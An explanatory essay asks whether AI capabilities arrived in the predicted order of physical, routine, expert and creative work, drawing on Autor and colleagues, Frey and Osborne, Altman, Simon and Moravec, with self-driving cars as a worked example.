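# Did AI capabilities arrive in the predicted order? Physical labour, routine cognition and creative work

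## The predicted order and what counts as arrival

Forecasts about automation usually predict the order in which machines will learn to do different kinds of human work, as well as the dates. Many people once expected physical labour, such as lifting, assembling, driving and cleaning, to be automated first. Routine mental work such as bookkeeping would come next. Expert reasoning, the work of programmers, doctors and scientists, would follow much later, and creative work would come last or never.

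The sequence is well known partly because people have said it failed. In *DALL•E 2*, a 2022 post launching an image generator from his company OpenAI, Sam Altman called a shorter version of the sequence the conventional wisdom of a decade earlier and wrote that the opposite order now looked likely. Ivanov (2023), in *Sam Altman*, transcribed another remark by Altman that includes all four steps. By 2022, computers could produce images on request and help with programming, but no robot could do a plumber's job.

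The forecast combines several claims, so it may not be the plain failure it appears to be. Some were true long before 2020, and others can't be scored until someone specifies what the machine has to do and how well.

The prediction that physical labour would be automated first was right about factory welding but is still wrong about plumbing. Both are physical labour, but they have almost nothing in common as engineering problems. A welding arm in a car factory repeats a motion that somebody specified in advance, in a space built around it. A plumber under an unfamiliar sink has to find the leak, work out what the last plumber did, and get a wrench onto a corroded fitting by feel.

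Creative work splits in a similar way, since it includes both drawing a stock illustration of a handshake and inventing a new style of art. In *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023), a reappraisal of their own earlier forecasts, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne held that the new systems were good at recombining existing work and poor at conceptual leaps. Their example of a leap is Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain*, a urinal that he bought from a plumbing supplier and presented as art. They asked what Duchamp could have typed into an image generator to get it. They argued that a system improves when its builders can say what it should aim for, and nobody can say that in advance about a style that does not exist yet. Their low opinion of what machines could do rests on the chatbots of 2023 and may be out of date. The distinction does not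 depend on that opinion, so a forecaster who says "creative work comes last" still has to say which kind.

### Routine and non-routine tasks

Of the four steps, only routine mental work has something like a definition in its name, and that definition comes from economics. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. A person could write out such a task in full, with an instruction for every case that might come up. A non-routine task needs judgement, adaptation or skill that nobody can fully state as rules. The economists drew on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that people know more than they can tell. A good driver, for example, cannot turn the skill into a set of instructions.

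Each sort of task occurs in both manual and mental work, which makes four kinds. The examples are from Autor and colleagues.

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| **By hand** | Moving a windshield into place on an assembly line | Cleaning a building |
| **By mind** | Keeping records | Diagnosing an illness |

A task can be routine in this sense without being dull or unskilled. Long division is entirely routine, even though it takes years of schooling. Tidying a child's bedroom takes no schooling, but it is not routine because nobody can list in advance what will be on the floor.

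A task is "non-routine" if people don't understand its rules well enough to program them. A machine that learns from examples can sometimes do such a task without anyone understanding the rules. In 2003 the economists' examples of non-routine tasks were driving a car through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a personal cheque, and machines now do both.

The four-step sequence fits this grid poorly. Physical labour covers the whole top row, from assembly-line work to cleaning. Expert reasoning and creative work are separate steps in the sequence but share a single cell in the grid, because Autor and colleagues listed creativity alongside general problem-solving among the things that did not yet lend themselves to computers. The difficulty of writing down rules therefore gives no reason to expect creative work to arrive after expert reasoning. That prediction needs a further argument,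 perhaps about originality or human feeling.

A task can also move from one column to the other without any improvement in the machine, because people can change the surroundings. Autor and colleagues credit the point to Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, who noted in 1960 that controlling the environment is a substitute for flexibility. Frey and Osborne give the example of lamplighters, whom engineers replaced by installing electric lamps switched from a substation, without building a robot that could carry a ladder and climb lampposts. Amazon did something similar on a small scale when it used stickers to guide robots around its warehouses. Whether a forecast about physical labour came true can therefore depend on whether the forecaster would count tasks automated by changing the surroundings.

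### Three thresholds

Even after a forecaster has specified a task and its setting, there are at least three common standards for when a machine counts as able to do it.

The loosest threshold is a first demonstration, meaning that a machine has done the task once, perhaps in favourable conditions with experts standing by. A program called AARON was producing line drawings in the 1970s, and galleries around the world exhibited them, so by this standard creative work arrived half a century ago. Reliable performance means that the machine does the task about as well as a competent person, over many attempts, in ordinary conditions and without anyone on hand to rescue it. Affordable everyday use also requires that ordinary customers can have a machine do the task when they want, for about what a person would charge or less.

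How long a task takes to get from one threshold to the next depends heavily on how much harm a mistake can do. Frey and Osborne compare a chatbot that invents references for an essay with a driverless car that sees something that is not there. The car's mistake can cause a crash, which can't be undone the way a false reference can be deleted. A writing program that goes wrong one time in twenty may therefore be useful to millions of people as soon as it exists, while a car with the same record is not safe enough for public roads. Mistakes in much physical work are also hard to undo, so two tasks first demonstrated at the same time may reach everyday use many years apart.

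Forecasters often combine the thresholds. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016 and asked most of them when unaided machines would accomplish every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". That wording covers both quality and price but omits actual use. The pooled answers gave a 50% chance within 45 years. A smaller group was asked when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their answers put the 50% point 122 years away. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, since an occupation is made of tasks. A gap of 77 years between two such similar questions suggests that the respondents had no settled idea of the event they were dating, and is a reason to treat any single year from a survey with some suspicion.

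Employment is separate from all three. People may still be paid to do a task that a machine does well and cheaply, because of law, habit or customers' preferences. Machines may also change a job without abolishing it. Cash machines took over many of a bank teller's functions, but they cannot verify a signature or chat while counting the money. Autor and colleagues estimated that changes within occupations, which a count of job titles would miss, accounted for almost half of the shift towards college-educated workers that they attributed to computers.

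### Driving as a worked example

In the summer of 1987, a five-ton van from the Bundeswehr University Munich drove itself along more than 20 kilometres of empty autobahn at up to 96 km/h, according to Dyna Vision, the project's own timeline. The timeline also describes two cars that carried guests through three-lane motorway traffic near Paris in 1994 and could change lanes by themselves once the safety driver agreed.

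The American counterpart came in July 1995, when a minivan called Navlab 5 travelled 2,850 miles from Pittsburgh to San Diego and steered itself for all but 50 of them, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015). The two researchers on board worked the throttle and brake, according to the Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5*. They also took the wheel when fresh tarmac had no lane markings or the sun was too low for the camera.

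The first demonstration of autonomous driving could date from 1987, 1994 or 1995. More than twenty years later, Freeman (2017), in *The long road to autonomous vehicles*, asked why the roads were not full of such cars. Experts answered that the technology was not yet good enough or affordable enough, which roughly matches the other two thresholds.

Waymo (2020), the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, dates the world's first ride in a self-driving car on public roads to October 2015, in Austin, Texas. The Munich and Pittsburgh teams had already put self-driving cars on public roads, so the claim makes sense only if the car must have no human driver at all. The passenger in Austin was a blind man who could not have taken over. The car had a top speed of 25 mph. On 8 October 2020, Waymo opened a driverless service to the general public in part of Phoenix, Arizona.

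Evidence of reliability took longer still, because serious crashes are rare and a fair comparison with human drivers needs millions of miles. Kusano and colleagues (2024), as summarised in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), made such a comparison over 7.1 million miles and found a rate of injury crashes 80% below the human benchmark. On everyday use, Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026) reported that Waymo operated in 14 cities that September, and Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026) reported about 357,000 rides a week in California alone. Affordability is less clear, because Carscoops' *Zoox Robotaxi Skips The Human Driver* (2026) warned that a ride with Zoox, a rival firm, could cost more than an Uber. In late 2026 driving has probably passed the last threshold in parts of some American cities,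 but plainly not in most of the world.

Depending on the definition, the arrival date for driving therefore falls anywhere between 1987 and some year still to come. If arrival requires a real journey on a public road, the date is 1995 if someone may sit ready to take the wheel, and 2015 if not.

This affects how we judge forecasts. Dean Pomerleau, one of the two researchers in the minivan, recalled in 2015 that in 1995 his team had predicted fully autonomous driving in 10 to 20 years. If the Austin ride counts as arrival, that was about right. If arrival means a service the public can use, the forecast was at least five years too early. If it means affordable rides wherever people drive, those still don't exist more than thirty years after the forecast.

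The threshold can also reverse the order of two tasks, such as driving and writing a decent essay on request. Computers had steered vehicles across whole countries by 1995, whereas in the early 2010s the most celebrated chatbot, Eugene Goostman, could fool only a minority of its judges, even by posing as a boy from Odessa with poor language skills. Driving therefore came first if arrival means a first demonstration. If it means affordable everyday use, essay writing came first, because anyone with an internet connection could get an essay from ChatGPT in late 2022, when hardly anyone could hail a driverless car. The same pair can be used to argue that physical work came before mental work or after it.

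These dates do not show what happened to drivers' livelihoods. Tidmarsh (2026), in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*, reported an analysis by the data firm Gridwise in which Los Angeles ride-hailing drivers had worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. The timing suggests that Waymo may have contributed, but does not by itself separate its effect from those of other changes in the city over the same period.

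### What changed around 2020, and three views of the order

AI's surprising progress in writing and drawing came from a change in how people build AI systems. Around 2020 developers began to train very large neural networks, programs with billions of adjustable numbers, on text and images from the internet. A language model learned to predict the next word, and in doing so learned a good deal about facts, style and programming. A few years later developers trained these models further on checkable tasks, whose results someone can quickly and cheaply judge right or wrong, such as a calculation or a program that must pass tests. Neither kind of training requires anyone to write down the rules of the task, so the line between routine and non-routine work no longer marks the limit of what a machine can do.

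There are three main views about the order in which work is automated. One is that routine work, manual or mental, is automated first and creative work last. Another is that machines master reasoning before bodily skill, so a chess player or an accountant is more likely to be replaced than a cleaner. This is known as Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that it was easier to make computers do well on intelligence tests than to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. The third view is that there is no general order, and each task is automated when somebody happens to find a method that works on it.

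## The forecast that routine work goes first and creative work last

The view that machines take over routine work first has a good record. In the last decades of the twentieth century, computers took over much of the calculating and record-keeping done by bookkeepers, cashiers and telephone operators, and economists developed a model to explain why. The idea that creative work goes last rests on a separate argument, which has held up less well. The popular forecast also predicted that machines would take over physical labour before mental labour, which does not follow from the economists' model.

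### Why routine work went first

Autor and colleagues compared the computer to the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns by following instructions on punched cards. Computers in 2003 still worked on the same principle. The big change was that computing power had become more than a trillion times cheaper, so employers kept finding tasks that a program could do for less than a worker's wage.

The economists put this into a short equation for the output of an economy:

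Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

Here L_R is routine labour, C is computers, L_N is non-routine labour, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Routine labour and computers are added together, so one can replace the other. A routine worker therefore cannot earn more than it costs to have a computer do the same work, and the wage falls as computers get cheaper. Non-routine labour multiplies this combined routine input, so it becomes more valuable as that input grows. A lawyer, for example, does better research when a computer can search the whole literature. If β is one half, quadrupling the routine input doubles what an extra hour of non-routine work adds to output.

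The model predicted that computers would replace people in routine work, whether manual or mental. They would help people who did non-routine mental work, such as managing staff, and make little difference to non-routine manual work, such as truck driving. The model therefore implies that computers would take over routine work before non-routine work, but it gives no reason to expect them to take over manual work before mental work.

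The economists tested the model by combining official job descriptions with census and survey records of American workers from 1960 to 1998. They scored each kind of task on a scale that set the 1960 average at 50. By 1998 non-routine analysis had risen to 58.7, while routine mental work had fallen to 44.4 and routine manual work to 49.2. The shift was concentrated in the industries that adopted computers fastest, and it was small in the 1960s, before computers had spread.

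The score for routine mental work also began falling first, slipping slightly in the 1970s while the score for routine manual work was still rising. It then fell faster than the manual score in the 1980s and 1990s. These figures give little support to the idea that physical work would be automated first. They don't prove that machines could do clerical work before assembly work, though, because factories had been mechanising repetitive manual labour since the Industrial Revolution.

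Non-routine manual work fell the most, to 41.3. Computers are an unlikely cause, because the fall was fastest in the 1960s and had nearly stopped by the 1990s. The fall is therefore weak evidence against a model in which computers do not affect such work.

Autor and colleagues were careful about how long their rule would last, writing that the need for explicit instructions was a limit "at present". In a footnote, they said that neural networks and other pattern-recognition software had played little part in the computer revolution so far. The rule no longer holds because of later systems of that kind.

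### Tasks that economists called hard

Daniel Susskind's *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Machines in Economics* (2017) collects cases in which economists in this tradition called a task hard to automate shortly before a machine did some version of it.

| Task | Year economists called it hard | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Driving a car | 2003 | A type of driverless car appeared in 2005 |
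| Taking orders and waiting at tables | 2013 | Two American restaurant chains announced 100,000 tablets for ordering and paying later that year |
| Identifying a bird from a fleeting glimpse | 2015 | A company or laboratory released an app for it later that year |

Some of these cases are stronger than others. Tablets took customers' orders but didn't bring the food, so the restaurants had rearranged the waiter's job more than they had automated it. Susskind conceded that the cars of 2005 had a low level of autonomy, and his evidence that machines were helping to care for the elderly included a therapeutic toy seal. Medical diagnosis, which Autor and colleagues had listed as non-routine, is a better example. Researchers had built a program that used 129,450 past cases to judge, about as accurately as dermatologists, whether a mark on the skin in a photograph was cancerous.

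Economists explained cases like these by saying that the tasks had been more routine than anyone realised, and that a learning machine infers the unstated rules that people follow. For instance, software can find a pattern in a judge's decisions even if the judge does not experience sentencing or ruling as routine.

Susskind thought this explanation incomplete, because a machine need not follow a person's rules, stated or unstated. His example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It examined 200 million moves a second, which is nothing like how Kasparov played. If machines can use different methods, it no longer matters whether people can explain how they do a task. Susskind even thought some tasks might be easier to automate because people do them without thinking. He cited a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Andrew Ng, that AI could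 probably automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought.

Susskind proposed asking whether a task is "routinisable", meaning that somebody can compose a routine that would let a machine do it. This correction is sound but not much use for forecasting, because often the only way to find out that a task is routinisable is to watch a machine do it. To predict the order, a forecaster needs to know beforehand what makes some tasks harder for machines than others.

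### Frey and Osborne's three bottlenecks

Four years before Susskind's paper, Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, had tried to supply exactly that. They thought that the line between routine and non-routine work would not hold in the new century, because machines were already crossing it. Given enough data, they argued, machines could already do almost any task that avoided three bottlenecks:

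- **Perception and manipulation:** recognising and handling irregular objects, especially in a cluttered place such as a home, and recovering after dropping one.
- **Creative intelligence:** producing ideas or objects that are both new and valuable.
- **Social intelligence:** negotiating, persuading and caring for people.

Their argument about creativity is the best reason anyone in this debate gave for expecting creative work to be automated late. Drawing on the creativity researcher Margaret Boden, they argued that the difficulty was to state what makes a new thing good, clearly enough to put it in a program. They did not think novelty itself was difficult, since AARON could already draw and a program called EMI composed music in the styles of various human composers. Tastes also differ between cultures and change over time, so even a clear statement would not settle what counts as good.

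The argument's weak point is its assumption that somebody has to state the values, because a system can learn much of what people like from examples. Frey and Osborne came close to seeing this when they wrote that a computer could make a subtle joke if it had knowledge as rich as a person's and a way to measure the joke's subtlety. Ten years later, they observed that both now existed.

They turned the three bottlenecks into numbers in four steps.

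1. They took 702 occupations, covering about 138 million American jobs, from O\*NET, a database in which the US Department of Labor records what each job involves.
2. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they chose the 70 occupations they felt surest about and labelled each one 1 or 0. A job got a 1 only if they thought that current equipment, with enough data, could do every one of its tasks.
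3. They picked nine O\*NET ratings to stand for the bottlenecks, including manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. On the dexterity scale, screwing in a light bulb is low, packing oranges quickly is in the middle, and open-heart surgery is high.
4. They trained a statistical classifier on the 70 labelled jobs. It learned which combinations of ratings went with a 1, and then produced a probability of automation for all 702.

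The classifier's probabilities could contradict the labels it was trained on. For example, the researchers had labelled waiters as not automatable and surveyors as automatable, but the classifier gave waiters a 0.94 probability of being automatable and surveyors only 0.38.

To check the method, Frey and Osborne trained the classifier on half of the labelled jobs and tested it on the other half, repeating this with 100 random splits. It scored 0.894 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. Given one job with each label, it would rank the one labelled automatable higher about nine times out of ten. That is a good score, but it only shows that the labels fitted the nine ratings consistently, not that they were right. If the researchers who labelled the jobs shared a mistaken belief about creative work, that mistake would have carried over into the classifier's estimates for the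 other 632 occupations.

Frey and Osborne's best-known result was that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation, meaning a probability above 0.7. Another 19% was at medium risk and 33% at low risk. The 47% covered jobs that machines could potentially do "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". Frey and Osborne said they did not try to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated, though newspaper readers could easily take the figure as a forecast of unemployment.

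They also suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, which makes the study a forecast of the order in which jobs would be automated. In a first wave, computers would replace most workers in transport, logistics, office support and factory production, along with many in sales, services and construction. Progress would then slow to a "technological plateau" while engineers gradually improved robots' perception and dexterity. A second wave would begin only when machines acquired creative and social intelligence.

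| First wave (above 0.7) | Plateau (0.3 to 0.7) | Second wave (below 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers 0.99 | Maids and housekeepers 0.69 | Reporters 0.11 |
| Bookkeeping clerks 0.98 | Janitors 0.66 | Graphic designers 0.08 |
| Restaurant cooks 0.96 | Car mechanics 0.59 | Mathematicians 0.05 |
| Roofers 0.90 | Computer programmers 0.48 | Application software developers 0.04 |
| Taxi drivers 0.89 | Interpreters and translators 0.38 | Painters, sculptors and illustrators 0.04 |
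| Heavy truck drivers 0.79 | Plumbers 0.35 | Art directors 0.02 |

Frey and Osborne's work is a clear academic statement of the forecast that creative work would be automated last. It doesn't put physical work first, because bookkeepers and taxi drivers are both in the first wave and plumbers come later. In *Future of Employment Presentation Slides*, Frey and Osborne expected robots in warehouses, hospitals and airports long before homes. They also expected people to still be good for creativity and social intelligence once machines could drive, serve customers and search through data.

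The estimates for manual work look odd now. They put roofers and restaurant cooks at far higher risk of automation than illustrators, even though the researchers warned that robots were unlikely to match human perception and handling within a decade or two. Needing these skills hardly lowered a job's estimated risk. The average rating for manual dexterity was 36 among high-risk jobs and only 22 among low-risk ones. This is probably because the researchers had labelled sewing-machine operators, sheet-metal workers and dishwashers as automatable, and from examples like these the classifier would learn that manual skill was no obstacle to automation.

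Software is an example of the opposite mistake. In the text, Frey and Osborne wrote that computers might soon do much of a software engineer's work. They explained that large databases of code could let an algorithm learn to write programs that met a person's specification. This was a remarkably good forecast for 2013. But the classifier used only the nine ratings, and none of the 70 labelled jobs was a programming job. The table therefore gave application developers a probability of 0.04, probably because their work called for originality.

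At least one correct forecast also looks accidental. In their 2023 reappraisal, Frey and Osborne pointed out that they had rated fashion models as high-risk, with a 0.98 probability of automation, and that companies were producing digital models in large numbers a few years later. But none of the nine ratings the classifier used covered generating pictures of people, so the forecast was not based on any information about the technology that would threaten fashion models.

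### Sam Altman on both sides

The popular version of the forecast is well known largely because of Sam Altman, who once held it and later changed his view. *How Sam Altman got it wrong on a key part of AI* (Jones, 2023) quotes him speaking at a Wall Street Journal conference in 2014, when he was president of the startup investor Y Combinator. Altman expected a computer doctor to beat a human one at crunching numbers, but said of cases that needed judgement, creativity or empathy that "we are nowhere near any computer system that is any good at this".

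That was a fair description of computers in 2014. It is also a simpler claim than the four-step sequence. In the quoted remark, Altman contrasts calculation with creativity and empathy and does not mention physical labour.

By the summer of 2021, Altman expected a different order. SwipeFile's *Sam Altman 2021 AI Prediction (it came true)* (2024) describes his tweet of 13 June, which predicted that AI would lower the cost of work done on computers faster than the cost of physical work, contrary to what people expected. He posted it ten months before OpenAI announced DALL•E 2, so he deserves some credit for a real forecast. The forecast was about cost, which has more to do with when a capability becomes affordable for everyday use than with when it is first demonstrated.

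In April 2022, Altman wrote that things now seemed to be going in "the opposite order", but his evidence was fairly limited. DALL•E 2 could produce a finished picture, while Copilot, an assistant for programmers, was by his own account still very far from writing a full program. This showed that AI could do some creative work before it could do most programming. It did not show that physical work came last, since robots were already welding in car factories.

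He returned to the same conference in October 2023 and said, "Creativity has been easier for AI than people thought". According to Jones, he recalled that people in 2014 had expected AI to do well at robotic and technical jobs but never to be a great creative thinker. He added that ten years earlier he would not have predicted GPT-4, then OpenAI's best language model.

Altman is a reliable source on what people in the technology industry believed, but not on what economists had forecast. He also runs a company that sells these systems, and it may benefit from the story that they astonished everyone.

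The older view still had support at OpenAI. Fortune (2024) reported that Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, thought "strictly repetitive" jobs were the most likely to disappear. She was talking about employment and Altman mostly about capability, so they may both have been right.

### The 2023 defence

Frey and Osborne had more to explain than Altman did because they had published their probabilities. In 2023, they acknowledged that they had rated journalists, scientists, software engineers, art directors and architects as low risk, and asked whether they had underestimated what machines would soon do. They concluded that the scope of automation had grown but that all three bottlenecks remained in a narrower form.

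In *Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI*, Frey and Osborne (2023) revised their earlier forecast most on social intelligence. Walmart was already using AI to negotiate prices with some suppliers, and they now thought machines could potentially do any task that people could do remotely. The exception was in-person work, where trust and long relationships matter. They argued, for example, that if a machine writes your love letters, the date itself matters more.

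They applied their distinction between recombination and original ideas to creative work. They thought a machine might write another Batman plot but not *The Seventh Seal*, Ingmar Bergman's film about a knight who plays chess with Death. They expected least from machines in physical work. They quoted Moravec with approval and expected robots to stay mainly in structured places such as warehouses, because mistakes elsewhere could be too dangerous.

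The 2023 assessment is presented as a defence of the 2013 bottlenecks. It keeps the same three obstacles but, without quite saying so, moves dexterity from the first to be overcome to one of the last. In the 2013 forecast, engineers would gradually overcome the dexterity obstacle during the plateau, and creative and social work would be automated only in the second wave. By 2023 machines were already doing some creative and social work remotely, and the assessment described jobs that depend on complex handling and perception as relatively safe.

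Several other parts of the defence have become less convincing. The two authors argued that generative AI was not yet an automation technology, because a person had to write the prompt, choose among the results and correct them. They compared it to satellite navigation, which let people who didn't know a city's streets drive for Uber. This increased competition among drivers, whose hourly earnings fell by about 10% where Uber arrived, but it did not automate the driving.

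The comparison suited the chatbots of 2023 better than the agents of 2026, which can carry out a long series of steps without a new prompt for each. Fortune (2026) reported Altman's view that AI had moved within a few months from simple coding help to complex tasks across many fields, and that people would very soon trust agents with work lasting days or weeks. The second claim is a forecast from someone selling the product, but the first describes a real change. SFist's *Sam Altman Posts Tone Deaf Tweet Thanking Coders for Making Themselves Obsolete* (2026) reported that in the same month he publicly thanked the people who had written complex software "character-by-character", as if that work were already over. Judging by the headline, programmers did not welcome the thanks, but few people would now give software development a 4% chance of automation.

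Frey and Osborne also expected progress to slow. They argued that developers had already used a large share of the internet as training data, and that chips would stop improving at the old rate by about 2025. Training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, much of it for energy. They proposed a tax on data to push companies towards systems that could learn from less data.

These worries were reasonable, but they mostly concerned improving models by making them bigger and training them on more text. Training on tasks with checkable answers gave developers another way to improve them. Frey and Osborne had noted in a footnote that a system's false statements might be fixable where there was a clear test of truth, but they thought most tasks had no such test. They underestimated how much valuable work does have one, including much programming and mathematics.

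Their distinction between recombination and originality is also hardest to defend in mathematics. They expected language models to compete with average human talent but not with the best, because the models learned from average text. Altman had predicted otherwise in *AI for the Next Era*, a 2022 conversation with the investor Reid Hoffman. He said the biggest mistake people were making was to think that language models would only repeat what others had done and never add to human knowledge. By late 2026 AI systems were proving major theorems, and a new proof is new knowledge by any ordinary standard.

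Part of Frey and Osborne's argument survives this. They made two claims about the work that would be hard to automate: that it was original, and that nobody could say in advance what would count as success. A new proof is original, but everyone agrees beforehand on what it has to establish, and a computer can check whether it does. There was no such test for whether Duchamp's urinal succeeded as art. The second claim may therefore still be right even though the first is not, but it applies to a much smaller share of creative work than Frey and Osborne rated low-risk in 2013.

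Their caution about physical work has held up better, except on driving. In 2023 they wrote that self-driving vehicles were still confined to fairly structured places such as harbours and mines, apart from some robotaxi trials. Waymo's public service has since gone well beyond that. Homes are less orderly than roads in most respects, and the 2013 warning about clutter and irregular objects still looks sensible there.

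Frey and Osborne said the bottlenecks would hold "in the absence of major breakthroughs". If training on checkable tasks was a major breakthrough, then strictly speaking they were not wrong. But that condition limits how much the forecast can help someone choosing a career, who needs to know which breakthrough is likely to come first.

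## The forecast that reasoning goes before bodily skill

By 1960, some AI pioneers were predicting that machines would master reasoning long before they could cross rough ground or pick an object out of a cluttered drawer. This order still surprised Altman in 2022. The dates they predicted were often wrong by decades. Their order has held up better than the popular one for manual work, but it was wrong about conversation, which Moravec ranked among the hardest abilities.

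### Simon's predictions of 1957 and 1960

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a speech at a banquet for operations researchers in Pittsburgh. He had prepared it with Allen Newell, another pioneer of AI, and the published version is Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints its four predictions, all for the next ten years:

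- A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements.

None of these predictions is about physical work. Simon and Newell gave music the same deadline as chess and mathematics, so they did not expect creative work to come last.

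Simon and Newell based their predictions on programs that already existed. With J. C. Shaw, they had written one that searched for proofs using heuristics, rules of thumb for deciding what to try when nobody has a sure method. A computer at the University of Illinois composed music using the counterpoint of Palestrina, a Renaissance composer, and another designed small electric motors to customers' specifications. They concluded that computers would soon handle problems with vague goals and no known method, such as most of those an executive faces.

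All of these programs were first demonstrations, whereas the chess prediction was about beating the best human player. It took forty years to get from programs that could play rudimentary chess in 1957 to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997. When the theorem prediction came true depends on which theorems count as important. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) pointed to EQP, a program that in 1996 proved an algebra conjecture mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. AI systems did not prove major theorems until 2026.

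In Rapaport and Simon (1998), an email exchange with a computer scientist who wanted a citation, Simon still called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. That verdict is generous, because the predictions specified ten years.

Simon also discussed physical abilities in a 1960 essay, "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", which Langlois (2002) quotes at length in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*. Simon observed that people no longer supplied much of the economy's energy, and that machines had taken over many simple, repetitive tasks for eye, brain and hand. He thought that people kept their greatest advantage in flexible problem-solving, flexible use of the senses and hands, and the ability to walk on rough ground as well as smooth.

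Simon also gave dates, which put reasoning before bodily skill, an order the list alone does not give. He said it would be surprising if computers did not match the brain's problem-solving within a decade, but "we are much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs". He still expected machines to be capable of every human function in an organisation in much less than 25 years. That puts reasoning at about 1970 and bodily skill some time before 1985. He was wrong about both dates, but robots still lag behind in the abilities he thought were harder.

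Simon listed problem-solving as a lasting human advantage, yet he also expected computers to match it by 1970. Langlois explains this apparent contradiction by comparative advantage, the principle that work goes to whoever is relatively better at it. Simon imagined computers that did arithmetic a thousand times faster than bookkeepers but took dictation only a hundred times faster than stenographers. He concluded that a firm would then employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers, even though computers were better at both jobs. So people need not stop doing tasks for a living in the same order that machines become capable of them.

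### Moravec's evolutionary argument

Hans Moravec, who built robots at Stanford and then at Carnegie Mellon, tried to explain why eyes and hands should be harder to replace than reasoning. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) described how researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s. Programs that only reasoned did their jobs about as well as first-year university students, while the robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely.

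The gap was still there twenty years later. Carnegie Mellon had produced two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but somebody had to type in the moves. A robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces would have been complicated and unreliable.

Moravec's explanation can be set out in four steps:

1. Natural selection has been improving perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, because animals depended on them to survive. Large parts of the human brain now do this work very efficiently.
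2. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Evolution has had little time to improve it, so the brain does it inefficiently.
3. To match a skill that the brain performs efficiently, a machine needs roughly as much computing power as the brain uses. To match an inefficient skill it needs far less.
4. Computers become more powerful over time, so they match people at reasoning first.

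People misjudge the difficulty, on this view, because almost everyone can see and walk, while few can play chess well.

Arithmetic is the extreme case. In 1873 William Shanks published 707 digits of π that he had spent several years calculating by hand, but a mistake spoiled every digit after the 527th. In 1989 a computer produced more than a billion digits. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, wrote that a person doing sums uses tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second. He added that the same brain, rewired into 10 billion arithmetic circuits each doing 100 calculations a second, would outperform the early computers by a factor of a million.

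In 1991 Moravec estimated that ordinary computers were a million times better than people at arithmetic, about equal at narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perception and movement.

The third step is the easiest to doubt. As Susskind pointed out, machines need not do a task the way people do it, so evolution may have missed an easy way to grasp a cup. A skill's age is also only a rough guide to how well evolution has refined it, and the researcher Ege Erdil has since revised this part of the argument. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts the pattern itself and thinks it only reflects which problems AI researchers chose to work on.

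The psychologist Steven Pinker turned the paradox into a forecast about jobs in his 1994 book *The Language Instinct*. He thought new machines would threaten stock analysts, petrochemical engineers and parole board members, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks were "secure in their jobs for decades to come". Thirty-two years later he looks right about gardeners and cooks, because no robot on sale can do either job in full. AI can also now do much of an analyst's reading, calculating and writing.

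Pinker's forecast was wrong about receptionists. Much of their work is answering questions and making appointments, which a language model can do. Pinker had grouped answering a question with recognising a face, lifting a pencil and walking across a room, as things that any four-year-old can do but engineers find extremely hard to reproduce. Phones now recognise their owners' faces and chatbots answer questions, but robots are still unreliable at handling things in an ordinary house. All these abilities are old and feel effortless to people, but machines acquired the ones that don't need a body much sooner.

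### How much computing a brain is worth

Moravec's argument implies that machines will match human perception when they have about as much computing power as a human brain. To estimate the brain's computing power, he started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It is one of the best understood parts of the nervous system, and robot vision programs do a similar job.

The retina reports on about a million points in an image, ten times a second, and detects edges and movement at each. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. Computing power is in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second:

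1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1,000 MIPS

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS

This estimate assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computation for its size as the retina, and that a program can do what a group of neurons does without simulating each one. Moravec acknowledged that his figure allowed only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which was probably too few to simulate a real one.

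Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue. An ordinary chess program used about 16,000 instructions to examine a position, so Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second were equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, one thirtieth of his estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply one thirtieth of his brain's computing power to chess, and took this as support for the estimate.

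The check is weak because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency independently. In 1991 Moravec had estimated the brain's capacity at ten trillion operations a second, or about 10 million MIPS. With that figure, Deep Blue would have matched Kasparov if he used his brain at about one-third efficiency, which is no less plausible.

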